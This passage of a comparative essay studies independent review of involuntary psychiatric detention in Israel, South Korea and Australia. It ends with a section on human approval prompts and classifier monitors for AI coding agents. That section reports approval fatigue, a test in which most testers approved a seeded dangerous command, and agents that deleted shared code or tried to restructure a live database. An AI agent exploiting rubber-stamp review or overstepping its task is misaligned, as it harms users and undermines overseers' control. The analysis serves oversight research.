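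The panels still seem to have this power. In 2021, the government said that more frequent tribunal hearings might make it necessary to abolish the panels, but the 2022 draft Bill did not mention them, and Lancaster University says they can still discharge patients.

The duplication that critics dislike could be useful to researchers. When a patient's detention comes up for renewal, a managers' panel and a tribunal may both review it within a few weeks. If hospitals recorded both decisions and the reasons for them, researchers could find cases where the tribunal, which has a psychiatrist, and the managers' panel, which doesn't, disagreed about the same patient. They could then see whether the psychiatrist had noticed something the managers' panel missed, or had talked the tribunal out of a release the managers' panel was willing to grant.

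## Israel: state-funded lawyers and the patients whom boards released

In Israel, a district psychiatric board decides whether a hospital can keep a patient against their will for more than two weeks. The board has two psychiatrists and a lawyer, who chairs it, so psychiatrists are in the majority, unlike in England. In 2004 Israel gave patients the right to a state-funded lawyer at these hearings. Hiday had doubted that lawyers supplied by the state would succeed as privately hired American lawyers had, and Israel offers a test. Israel also keeps a national register of psychiatric admissions, so researchers can see what happened to patients after a board released them.

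### The board before lawyers

A district psychiatrist, who is independent of the hospital, can order a seven-day stay and extend it by another seven days. The patient can appeal to the board during this period. After that, the hospital needs the board's approval to keep the patient, and an approval can last up to six months. The hospital has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than North Carolina's.

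Until the reform, hardly any patients had a lawyer, and boards worked fast. In a report on compulsory psychiatric examination and treatment, Israel's State Comptroller (2005) found that the health ministry paid board members by the case. The ministry had limited sittings to ten cases, partly to give each one enough time. In the Central district, boards exceeded this limit in 13 of the 26 sittings in the first three months of 2004, hearing 12 to 18 cases in each. The district psychiatrist blamed a shortage of staff.

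The chair's independence was also in doubt. An official committee warned in 2000 that government lawyers who chaired boards might have a conflict of interest, because they could later represent the state in court when a patient appealed. Over the next few years the authorities added 16 lawyers to the list of possible chairs, 11 of whom were state prosecutors in the district where they would sit.

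### What changed at the hearings

The share of patients with a lawyer rose from 5% in 2000 to 93.7% by 2010. The lawyer can read the medical records and cross-examine the treating psychiatrist. *From Opt-In to Opt-Out* (Cohen, Gilbar and Bendor, 2026) compares the transcripts of 51 Jerusalem hearings from 2000 with 53 from 2010 to see what difference this made.

The average transcript grew from about 30 lines to about 210, and both psychiatrists and patients gave longer evidence. The board always asked what the patient wanted when the patient had a lawyer, but it asked in at most a fifth of the other hearings, even though the question was on the standard form. The lawyer who chaired the board never dissented in the 2000 hearings but dissented in six of the 2010 hearings. Even then, only 60% of decisions included proper reasons, which the law requires in every case.

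Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. A longer transcript may mean a longer hearing or just a fuller record, which a lawyer planning an appeal would want. The 2010 comparison between patients with and without lawyers must include very few without one. At the national rate, only three or four of the 53 would have lacked a lawyer, and according to one caption in the article, none did. Patients who turn down a lawyer may also be less willing to talk to the board. Cohen ran the state's legal aid service for these patients in Jerusalem from 2010 to 2022, so the study is partly an assessment of that service by its former head.

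The lawyers have little time for each case. Raz (2024), in *Legal Representation by the Legal Aid of the Ministry of Justice*, describes a system in which one lawyer visits a ward, meets the patients and represents them all before the board the next day. A lawyer represents about 15 patients a day on average and sometimes more than 20, with hearings running late into the evening. Raz, who used to run this work nationally, concedes that the load can harm the quality of representation. Legal Aid tried giving each patient the same lawyer throughout, but the lawyers often could not get to court at short notice. Still, these patients speak to their lawyer before the hearing, unlike most patients at Virginia's repeat hearings.

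### Did boards release more patients?

Cohen, Bendor and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of legal representation on clinical measures*, used the national register to compare involuntary admissions in 2000 and 2010. They looked at patients discharged by either the treating psychiatrist or a board. Boards made 93 of 2,654 discharges in 2000 (3.5%) and 221 of 2,985 in 2010 (7.4%). The odds that a discharge came from a board were 2.2 times as high in 2010 (95% confidence interval 1.72 to 2.82).

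These percentages are shares of all discharges, not release rates at hearings. The discharges include patients who never went before a board, and the percentages leave out how often boards refused to release someone. If boards held 930 hearings in 2000 and 2,210 in 2010, and released one patient in ten in both years, they would have released 93 patients in 2000 and 221 in 2010. Their share of discharges would have doubled without any change in their willingness to overrule doctors.

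The number of hearings did rise, and in at least one district the rise began before the lawyers came. Boards in the Central district dealt with 1,410 patients in 2000 and 2,163 in 2003, according to the State Comptroller. Lawyers may have added to the increase later by helping patients appeal. That would be an effect of representation, but it would not mean that boards were examining each case more closely.

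Extra hearings do not seem to be the whole explanation. The Jerusalem files contained 51 hearings for 139 patients in 2000 and 53 for 130 patients in 2010, so hearings had become only slightly more common. But Cohen and colleagues found a significant rise in the share of patients whom boards released. The size of that rise is uncertain because there were so few hearings.

There is little sign that the prospect of facing a lawyer made doctors discharge patients sooner, as some English psychiatrists may do when a tribunal is approaching. The average stay of involuntary patients discharged by their doctors fell by 21% between 2000 and 2010. But the average stay of voluntary patients, who had no board hearings, fell by 27%, so hospitals were probably shortening stays for everyone.

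### What psychiatrists feared

When Israel's parliament debated the right to a lawyer, several psychiatrists objected that boards would release large numbers of patients before their treatment was complete, and that many would soon return to hospital. They also expected hearings to take up time that other patients needed, and to damage trust by setting doctors and patients against each other.

Early research seemed to support them. Maoz and Kriger, in *The influence of statutory representation for mentally ill involuntarily committed*, compared patients just before and after the reform. Among those who went before a board in the first two weeks, patients with lawyers returned to hospital sooner, after an average of 264 days instead of 472. But boards released only two patients on appeal in the earlier group and 11 in the later one, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

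The fears persisted after lawyers had become routine. A 2015 survey covered 192 psychiatrists who worked on closed wards or attended boards, about half of all such psychiatrists in the country. Of these, 64% said that lawyers had, to a large or moderate extent, caused patients to leave hospital too early, and all thought that lawyers had increased rapid readmission at least a little. Only 2% thought that lawyers had no influence on the board's decisions. However, 84% thought that having a lawyer helped patients to accept being in hospital against their will.

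### How the released patients fared

The 2024 study was designed to test these fears. If lawyers were persuading boards to release patients carelessly, those patients should have been readmitted sooner or more often than patients whose own doctors had judged them ready to leave.

| Year and who discharged the patient | Patients | Back in hospital within 30 days | Back within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
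| 2000, board | 93 | 9.7% | 25.8% |
| 2000, doctor | 2,561 | 11.6% | 30.3% |
| 2010, board | 221 | 13.1% | 28.5% |
| 2010, doctor | 2,764 | 12.2% | 30.2% |

In 2010, patients released by boards returned to hospital at about the same rate as those discharged by doctors. The additional patients whom boards released could still have done worse than the average, but a rough calculation suggests that the difference was small. If boards had accounted for the same share of discharges in 2010 as in 2000, they would have released about 105 patients. If those 105 returned at the rates seen in 2000, the other 116 must have had readmission rates of about 16% at 30 days and 31% at six months, compared with 12% and 30% for patients discharged by doctors. The 30-day rate is a little worse, but the estimate is based on only nine readmissions in 2000.

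This is good evidence against the prediction of mass releases followed by mass readmissions, but it does not prove that the extra releases were safe. With 221 patients, the true 30-day readmission rate after a board release could have been from about 9% to 18%. The two groups are also ten years apart, and in that time Israel's psychiatric drugs, admission procedures and supply of hospital beds changed.

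Selection bias is harder to account for. Doctors may keep the most seriously ill patients longest and eventually discharge them with a high risk of relapse. Patients released by a board could then be readmitted at the same rate as patients discharged by doctors, even if they would have done better with a longer stay.

Some board releases may not have overruled the treating doctor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that doctors could have sent the board patients they already thought ready to leave, so that the board would take responsibility. Jain and Appelbaum (2018), in *Balancing autonomy and beneficence at the time of psychiatric discharge*, point out that the law protects board members, but not the treating psychiatrist, from being sued. They cite a survey of 213 Israeli psychiatrists and trainees in which 62% said they practised defensively and 54% admitted recommending unwarranted hospital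 stays for suicidal patients. If doctors sent the boards many easy cases, the boards' overall results would overstate how well they decided disputed ones.

Readmission is also an imperfect measure of harm. It misses patients who die, attack someone without returning to hospital, or stop treatment and suffer at home. Readmission rates can fall because hospitals have fewer beds or officials are more reluctant to detain people. As with the Cambridge releases, a relapse does not show that the board misapplied the law.

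### A less favourable comparison

A study of the same register three years later found that patients released by boards did worse than those released by doctors. Argo, Barash and colleagues (2017), in *A comparison of decisions to discharge committed psychiatric patients*, followed discharges from 2013 for a year. They excluded patients detained by criminal courts and those with certain diagnoses, such as dementia, leaving 471 discharges by boards and 4,165 by doctors.

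| Back in hospital within | Any readmission: board | Any readmission: doctor | Involuntary: board | Involuntary: doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20.0% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| 180 days | 43.7% | 36.7% | 22.7% | 15.2% |
| One year | 55.8% | 49.4% | 29.9% | 21.4% |

The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis and length of stay. They concluded that boards may be wrong to assume that patients do better at home than in a long hospital stay. They also compared the boards to a new surgical procedure, which doctors would probably abandon if it had worse results than the old one.

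The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. At 30 days, the odds of readmission in the 2013 data were about 1.4 times as high after a board release. The 2010 data gave a ratio of 1.08, but the confidence interval ran up to 1.63, so they don't rule out a difference as large as the one in 2013. The disagreement is clearer at six months, because the 2013 ratio of about 1.3 lies just outside the 2010 interval.

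Part of the remaining difference may come from how the researchers counted. The 2010 study used only each patient's first admission of the year, while Argo and colleagues counted every discharge, so patients who were readmitted could appear several times. They also included people who began as involuntary patients and later agreed to stay. Those patients had accepted treatment, and most of them probably ended up in the doctors' group, which would have improved its results. But the doctors' patients had also been in hospital more often before, which would normally predict more readmissions, so their history cannot explain why they did better.

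Both studies could have missed the worst outcomes. Argo and colleagues excluded patients who had died, seven from the board group and 72 from the doctors' group, because they could not be readmitted. Many of the 72 may have died in hospital, since only a doctor can sign the discharge of a patient who dies there. But if any of the seven killed themselves after a board released them, the study did not count their release as a failure.

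If boards caused the whole gap, about seven more patients in every hundred returned to hospital within 180 days of a board release than of a doctor's discharge. That harm is real, but Jain and Appelbaum weigh it against the extra time that doctors' patients spent in hospital. Those patients stayed out for a median of 211 days, 36 days longer than the 175 after a board release, but they had first spent an average of 76 days in hospital instead of 30, or 46 days more. By this estimate, the longer stay gave them no more time at liberty. The estimate is rough because it compares medians with averages, and a few very long stays raised the average for doctors' patients.

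Timing may matter more than who makes the decision. Mor, Shachar and colleagues (2022), in *Re-admission after early discharge from involuntary hospitalization of psychiatric patients*, studied 3,160 involuntary stays in Tel Aviv between 2010 and 2015. Within a year, 41.7% of patients released by a board were readmitted, compared with 42.6% of those who stayed as long as the psychiatrist first recommended. But among patients released in the first month, the readmission rates were 58.4% after a board release and 46.4% in the comparison group. Among those released later, the rates were 14.8% and 53.6%.

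The 2013 data are partly consistent with this, because the gap between boards and doctors was widest for stays of eight to 30 days and was not statistically significant for longer ones. But they do not show that boards did better than doctors after a month. The readmission rate of 14.8% is so far below the others that the patients released later probably differed in some way the comparison did not capture.

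Comparing districts as each gained state-funded lawyers would be a better test than comparing 2000 with 2010. Legal Aid began with a pilot in Jerusalem in 2002 and did not cover the whole country until March 2007, so for several years only some districts had these lawyers. If releases and readmissions changed in each district when its lawyers arrived, new drugs or a national shortage of beds would be a much less likely explanation. The register already holds the admissions data for those years.

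## High-volume review in South Korea and Australia

South Korea reviews involuntary psychiatric admissions within a month, whether or not the patient objects. This protects people who would never apply to an English tribunal or appeal to an Israeli board, but it gives the reviewers about 3,000 cases a month. Tribunals in the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria spend much longer on each case, yet patients in New South Wales seem to have been even less likely to be released.

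### Korea's admission committees

Until 2017, a Korean hospital could detain a patient for six months with the consent of two guardians, usually relatives, and a diagnosis from one psychiatrist. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that this restricted liberty too much, partly because nobody independent checked the decision. Under the new law, the patient must both need treatment and pose a danger, and a second psychiatrist from another institution must agree to the detention within two weeks. If the second psychiatrist disagrees, the hospital must release the patient. A Committee for Examination as to Legitimacy of Admission then reviews the case.

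The committees began work in 2018 at five national mental hospitals. In *Stakeholders' Experiences Related to the Admission Review Committee*, Shin, Cho and colleagues (2021) explain that a hospital must report an involuntary admission within three days and that a subcommittee of five to 15 members must decide within a month. The members are psychiatrists, lawyers, mental health workers, and patients' relatives or former patients, although two of the five hospitals had no former patients on their subcommittees. A psychiatrist usually chairs the subcommittee.

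The committees released 573 of 36,096 people (1.6%) from July 2018 to June 2019, according to *A Review of the Admission System for Mental Disorders in South Korea* (Go, Shin and colleagues, 2020).

Some reluctant patients never reach a committee. The new law created "consented admission", which requires the patient and one guardian to agree and counts as voluntary. If the patient later asks to leave and the guardian objects, the hospital can refuse for 72 hours and change the type of admission. At the end of 2018, 33% of psychiatric inpatients were officially involuntary. Including consented admissions would raise the figure to 53%. Many of these patients may have wanted treatment, but the pressure on Chicago patients to sign suggests that some did not.

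### Ninety seconds a case

Shin and colleagues interviewed 27 people in late 2020, including 21 committee members. One psychiatrist who chaired a subcommittee said it dealt with 70 to 80 cases in two hours. That averages 90 to 103 seconds per case, about the same as the 1.6 minutes (96 seconds) that Scheff reported for an American city court in the 1960s.

As a remedy, the chair had proposed that staff read every file carefully and pass on only the doubtful ones, perhaps five to ten in 80, for the members to discuss properly. Each doubtful case would then have received between 12 and 24 minutes. The hospital refused because every member had to vote on every case. The plan would also have made staff the only real reviewers of the other 70 or more files, and it would have worked only if they were good at recognizing which files were doubtful.

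The committees mostly decide on paper. Go and colleagues report that only 23% of cases involved a face-to-face review, but do not make clear whether this includes the separate reviews of longer stays. An investigator, not a committee member, sees the patient. Patients can ask for an interview, and the chair can order one if there are signs of coercion in the file. Investigators told Shin and colleagues that patients often forgot what they had signed on admission, and some were surprised to learn that they had requested an interview. During the pandemic, phone and video calls replaced most visits. One investigator worried that hospital staff could sit beside the patient during a call and influence the answers.

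The pace also made it harder for members without medical training to contribute. A former patient on one committee had to ask what "sedation" meant, and said a professor had complained that the meeting would never finish if members asked such questions. A mental health worker thought the other members tended to go along with the doctors and lawyers because of their status.

These interviews cannot show how common such problems were. The national hospitals recommended many of the participants, and one of them funded the study. However, people chosen this way had little reason to exaggerate their own committees' faults, so their complaints about speed are fairly credible.

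### Is procedure easier to fault?

The most common reason for release in 2018–19 was unlawful coercion in bringing the patient to hospital, such as physical restraint or assault. It accounted for 19.2% of releases, or about 110 people. By 2023, missing documents were a more common reason. South Korea's National Assembly Library (2024), in *Data & Law*, lists 612 adverse decisions, including 228 for missing documents and 107 for unlawful transport. At least 60% of the 612 concerned documents, deadlines, transport or a guardian's status rather than the patient's condition.

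If the committees reviewed about as many cases in 2023 as in 2018–19, the release rate was still about 1.7%, and they refused at most 0.7% of admissions for clinical reasons. They may therefore have enforced the admission rules quite strictly while approving almost every clinical judgement.

Reviewers probably find procedural faults more easily than clinical ones, because a missing form is visible in the file, while a plausible but mistaken diagnosis looks much like a correct one. A lawyer can also point out a missing form without claiming to know more psychiatry than the chair. One lawyer whom Shin and colleagues interviewed described the job as checking fairness and paperwork, and expected the chair to supply the accurate judgement. The law also gives committees less discretion over procedure, because they must refuse an unlawful admission even if they think the patient needs to be in hospital.

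But the figures do not prove that committees avoid clinical questions, because the second psychiatrist should already have stopped some of the admissions with weak clinical grounds, leaving fewer for the committee to find. We would need to know how often the second psychiatrist disagrees with the first. One psychiatrist thought it made no sense for a doctor who had seen the patient for five or ten minutes to overrule one who had watched the patient for a month, especially if the two doctors knew each other. If most second psychiatrists take this view, the second signature adds little to the first psychiatrist's opinion.

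Procedural review can still protect patients. Interviewees said private transport companies used to tie people up and take them to hospital, and that this had become much rarer because families and drivers knew the committee would ask about it. The number of releases for unlawful transport was almost the same in 2023 as in 2018–19, which doesn't suggest a continuing decline. Most of the improvement may have come as soon as the committees started, or the committees may have become better at detecting coercion. The National Assembly Library reports that the committees have been ordering more investigations on their own initiative.

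The government plans to change how patients reach hospital. The Korean news agency Newspim (2026) reported on 1 December that teams of police, fire and mental health staff would begin responding to psychiatric crises in 2027. If these teams use less unlawful force, the committees will find fewer transport violations. The release rate could then fall even if the committees are no more deferential than before.

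Refusals on procedural grounds also have downsides. One psychiatrist described a patient whom the committee released because the file did not explain why a guardian, out of contact for 30 years, could not act. The psychiatrist thought the patient was dangerous and needed treatment. In the earlier worked example's terms, the refusal was correct if a "wrong" recommendation is an unlawful one, but a mistake if it is a clinically unjustified one. A high catch rate for one kind of error is therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers catch the other.

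### Smaller boards in Seoul

If overwork were the main reason for low release rates, giving reviewers fewer cases should raise those rates. Seoul tried something like this in 2009, under the older law, when it replaced one citywide board with 13 district boards for patients whom hospitals wanted to keep beyond six months. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2014) compared the results in *How can a change in the operating system*.

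| Year | Cases reviewed | Discharge ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 (one board) | 810 | 6.7% |
| 2009 (13 boards) | 945 | 3.3% |
| 2010 | 1,155 | 2.5% |
| 2011 | 1,099 | 5.2% |
| 2012 | 1,034 | 3.6% |

Each district board had an average of about 80 cases in 2012, roughly the number the admission committee chair described handling in two hours. The discharge rate fell even though patients were also more likely to meet someone from the review. The old board had arranged interviews in about 40% of cases, whereas six of the new boards interviewed every patient and five interviewed some.

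The comparison has no control group, and the numbers are small (about 54 discharge orders in 2008 and 37 in 2012). The rate doubled between 2010 and 2011 and then fell, so some of the change may be due to chance. Still, there is no evidence in these figures that lighter caseloads and more interviews led to more releases.

A survey of 63 board members suggests why. They rated the risk of harm as the most important factor in a discharge decision (4.9 out of 5), followed by whether the patient had a caregiver or a home (4.5). The patient's opinion scored 3.2, close to the bottom. Board members can learn a good deal about the risk of harm by interviewing a patient, but an interview can't solve a lack of housing. Among members who found it hard to order a discharge, 93% mentioned patients who were well enough to leave but had no social support.

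Seoul is also one of the few places with an outside estimate of how many hospital stays were unnecessary. A 2009 city study found that about 30% of psychiatric admissions were for social rather than medical reasons. If the same was true of the cases before the boards, a discharge rate of 3.6% means the boards caught at most 12% of the unnecessary stays. This figure is rough because the study was not limited to patients who had stayed beyond six months. A board member might also reasonably doubt that discharging a patient into homelessness would correct the mistake of admitting them.

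Families could also undo a discharge. Lee and colleagues cite a survey of caregivers who had repeatedly sent a relative back to hospital. Half said they would try another hospital if the board ordered a discharge.

A light caseload makes it practical to see every patient. In Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, a committee re-examines disputed decisions about admission and discharge. Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi-do to Conduct In-Person Investigations for All Psychiatric Patients* reports that the committee arranged face-to-face investigations for all 119 patients who asked for a review in 2023. To match that rate, the national admission committees would have had to arrange 36,096 investigations in their first full year.

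### Half-hour hearings in Australia

The latest Australian outcome figures in Go and colleagues' paper are from 2017–18. The table shows them alongside the paper's Korean and Taiwanese figures. The second Korean row covers local committees that decide whether to extend a hospital stay.

| Reviewer | Cases | Released | Compulsory treatment outside hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, admission committees | 36,096 | 1.6% | not given |
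| Korea, extension committees | 38,386 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| New South Wales tribunal | 6,806 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Victoria tribunal | not given | 5% | 55% |
| Taiwan review committee | 690 | 7.5% | not given |

The New South Wales tribunal released only 15 people in 6,806 hearings. Korea's admission committees released about seven times that share, and may have spent a twentieth as long on each case. This comparison runs against Go and colleagues' conclusion that Korea releases fewer patients than other countries with review systems.

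The NSW Mental Health Review Tribunal gives most hearings half an hour, longer than the averages in North Carolina in 1975 or at Western State Hospital in Virginia, where judges released far more patients at first hearings. Hearing time is therefore a poor guide to release rates across different systems. The New South Wales panel may have seen stronger cases for detention, because Go and colleagues say its hearings take place at least two weeks after admission, and by then hospitals had probably discharged many patients who recovered quickly. The Korean committees also found many procedural faults that might not have ended a detention in Australia.

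Caseload nevertheless limits how thorough a system can be. Hearing the 36,096 Korean admissions for half an hour each would have taken about 18,000 hours of sittings, compared with about 960 hours at the pace the Korean chair described. A country that wants to give every patient a hearing has to fund the hearings or have fewer involuntary admissions.

The New South Wales tribunal does not have to follow the formal rules of evidence, although it must be fair to both sides. Informality may help a patient who has no lawyer. But it probably also means that lawyers cannot threaten to have an absent psychiatrist's report excluded as hearsay, as lawyers in North Carolina did. The panel itself must make sure that the evidence meets the legal requirements.

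Patients have mixed opinions of these hearings. *Community Treatment Orders in Australia in the Context of International Literature*, a review of research on compulsory treatment outside hospital, describes a study by Carney and Tait in New South Wales, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory. Some patients in the study valued the chance to be heard but found limits on what they could discuss. Other researchers criticized tribunals for concentrating on the legal criteria and paying too little attention to family life and the side effects of medication.

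This is one side's view of fairness, and a panel that keeps to the legal criteria may be scrutinizing the case properly. But side effects can also matter to the legal question. For example, if a patient stopped taking a drug because it made them ill, the panel might conclude that a different drug would make compulsion unnecessary.

### Shorter orders in Victoria

A tribunal can also disagree with a psychiatrist without releasing the patient. *The role of the Mental Health Tribunal in setting duration* (Taylor-Sands and Nicholson, 2021) compared the length of the treatment orders that Victorian teams requested with the length the tribunal imposed. In about one in five hearings, the tribunal chose a different length, usually shorter.

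The release rate leaves out all of these decisions. Suppose psychiatrists ask for 1,000 year-long orders, and the tribunal refuses 50 and cuts 200 to six months. The release rate is 5%, but the tribunal has changed 25% of the recommendations. The refusals spare patients 50 years of compulsory treatment, and the shorter orders spare them 100 if nobody renews them. Virginia's judges, by contrast, chose the maximum length in more than nine out of ten commitments.

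The share of orders that were for treatment outside hospital (55% in Victoria) is less informative, because Go and colleagues do not say what the psychiatrists had requested. A tribunal that makes such an order may be sending a patient home against the psychiatrist's advice or approving the psychiatrist's plan.

Shortening an order is an easy way for reviewers to disagree, like the slight changes that English second-opinion doctors make to treatment plans. It achieves little if treating teams learn to ask for longer orders than they need.

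Taylor-Sands and Nicholson found that the main influences on the changes were the principles of Victoria's mental health law and information given at the hearing. Patients, their supporters or their lawyers often attended the hearings that led to an order of a different length, and the researchers suggest that they supplied information the tribunal needed. This is plausible and resembles what happened in North Carolina when somebody asked about danger. But patients who are well enough to attend may have stronger cases for a shorter order, so attendance may not have caused the change.

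Korea's experience suggests that reviewers do not necessarily use a middle option when they have one. Admission committees can only approve an admission or end it, and two of their investigators told Shin and colleagues they wanted more alternatives, such as conditional discharge. The committees that review longer stays already have several. In the year to June 2019, of 38,386 patients, they ordered treatment outside hospital for 16 and a further review within three months for 213. Go and colleagues blame the law for not saying who should provide the outside treatment or how. The same health ministry plan that creates the transport teams will require hospitals to refer discharged patients to community mental health centres, which could make release easier to approve if the centres have room for them.

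Shorter orders also add to the caseload. If a Victorian panel cuts a year-long order to six months and the treating team still wants to continue treatment, the tribunal has to hear the case again six months earlier. The patient gets another chance to challenge the treatment, but without extra members or sitting days, the tribunal must make each hearing shorter.

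## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

South Korea's committees had about 90 seconds for each case. People who use AI coding agents may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day while trying to get other work done. Studies of these users provide direct evidence about AI oversight, so we don't have to infer it from psychiatry. They also measure how often reviewers stop a recommendation that is known to be wrong, which the tribunal studies don't.

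A coding agent uses a language model to carry out software tasks on a user's computer. To fix a bug, it might read and edit the project's files and run commands to install a package or delete old files. Most of these steps are harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some that were not. For example, one agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another tried to restructure a live database.

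An agent can guard against this by asking the user before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a restricted area called a sandbox and asks only when an action would reach beyond it. The user can then approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

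The agent recommends an action and the user reviews it. Unlike a tribunal, the user set the task and wants it finished, and nobody argues for refusal as a patient's lawyer would.

### Approval rates

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many users click without reading.

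Human reviewers may well merely ratify what coding agents propose, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it if most of the requests are safe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude classified almost a million actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. In OpenAI's Codex, an automated reviewer can stand in for the user. OpenAI reports that this reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, yet caught between 96.1% and 99.3% of the dangerous cases in OpenAI's tests.

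In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. So some of the 3% of prompts that users refuse are probably for safe commands that serve the wrong goal.

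As the approval rate rose from 93% to 97%, refusals more than halved in five months. Growing carelessness could explain this, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands. Many users had also switched the prompts off by August, so those who still saw them may have differed from the earlier group.

Surveys give more direct evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

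Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review more carefully. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm. The dangerous command was a seeded error, so the share of testers who refused it is a catch rate.

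Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The company reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

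| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 910 testers who approved a plainly dangerous command were rubber-stamping, at least at that moment.

The others did a little better than chance. If testers refused ordinary commands as rarely as Claude Code's users do, refusing at random would have caught 3% of the dangerous ones. The actual catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

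The decline is consistent with approval fatigue and resembles how lawyers and examiners did less at Virginia's repeat hearings. But testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, so fatigue cannot be the main problem. Automation bias, which laboratory studies have examined more closely, may have contributed from the start. The decline may also be partly a selection effect, since the testers who got through 50 prompts could have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

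Testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own systems, because they had no files of their own to lose and each refusal could slow them down. Anthropic does not say how it calculated their pay or whether they earned anything for stopping a dangerous command. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. That is a reasonable policy, and the testers were working in that kind of environment.

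Other features of the test probably inflated the catch rate. People tend to take more care when they know someone is assessing them, and real mistakes are often less obvious than a command chosen to be clearly dangerous. The testers' skills are also unclear. The company's text calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, calls them developers. Someone who rarely uses shell commands might read the prompt attentively and still not recognise the danger.

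Human reviewers did much better in an independent experiment in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions, more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's test.

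Yan's participants had an easier job. The prompts were few and described each action in plain language, and more than a third were for something the user had not requested, which gave people a reason to stay alert. Some refusals may also have been a matter of taste. Only 35% let the assistant add $12 travel insurance, but 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task required neither. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, and they suggest that 13.6% reflects the conditions of one test rather than a fixed limit on what human reviewers can do.

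### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may be better suited to review because they describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, which the user can compare with what they wanted. A single command arrives in the middle of the work and is often hard to read, and the user has to work out what it does and why the agent needs it.

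A reviewer can read a command and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those 105, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. The reviewer is then like a tribunal that has only the psychiatrist's conclusion.

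However, the 39% is an overturn rate, which doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. Plans may be wrong far more often than commands, and a user can reject one because it is too complicated or leaves out a feature. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not carried it out yet. To find out whether people notice danger more easily in plans than in commands, researchers would have to put dangerous steps into some plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

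Reviewing plans also cannot replace reviewing commands. A user may sensibly approve a plan to tidy up old files, and the agent may then delete the wrong ones. Developers who check an agent's finished code can also miss harmful commands, because a command can expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But developers who inspected a line-by-line display of the agent's changes reported reviewing several risky types of action more closely, perhaps because the display gave them something concrete to check.

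Another option is to review whole categories of action in advance. In a second group of Yan's participants, each person set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions case by case. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133.

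Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users indicate whether they are refusing one action or ruling out an entire approach. Currently, an agent can try another command with the same purpose after a refusal, and the user has to notice the problem again.

### The classifier becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began opening new Claude Code sessions in "auto mode" for Pro, Max and Team subscribers who had not chosen another setting. In this mode, the classifier does most of the reviewing that the user would otherwise do. By November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

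Routine actions go ahead without review. A fast filter checks the others and blocks anything doubtful, and a slower check then reviews what the filter blocked. If an action is still blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The main argument for the change is the classifier's 89% catch rate. In the August test, keeping the human reviewer as well would have raised this only to 89.6%, because testers caught six commands that the classifier missed. A quarter of interactive sessions also already started with all permission checks bypassed, and almost any working classifier is an improvement for the users in those sessions.

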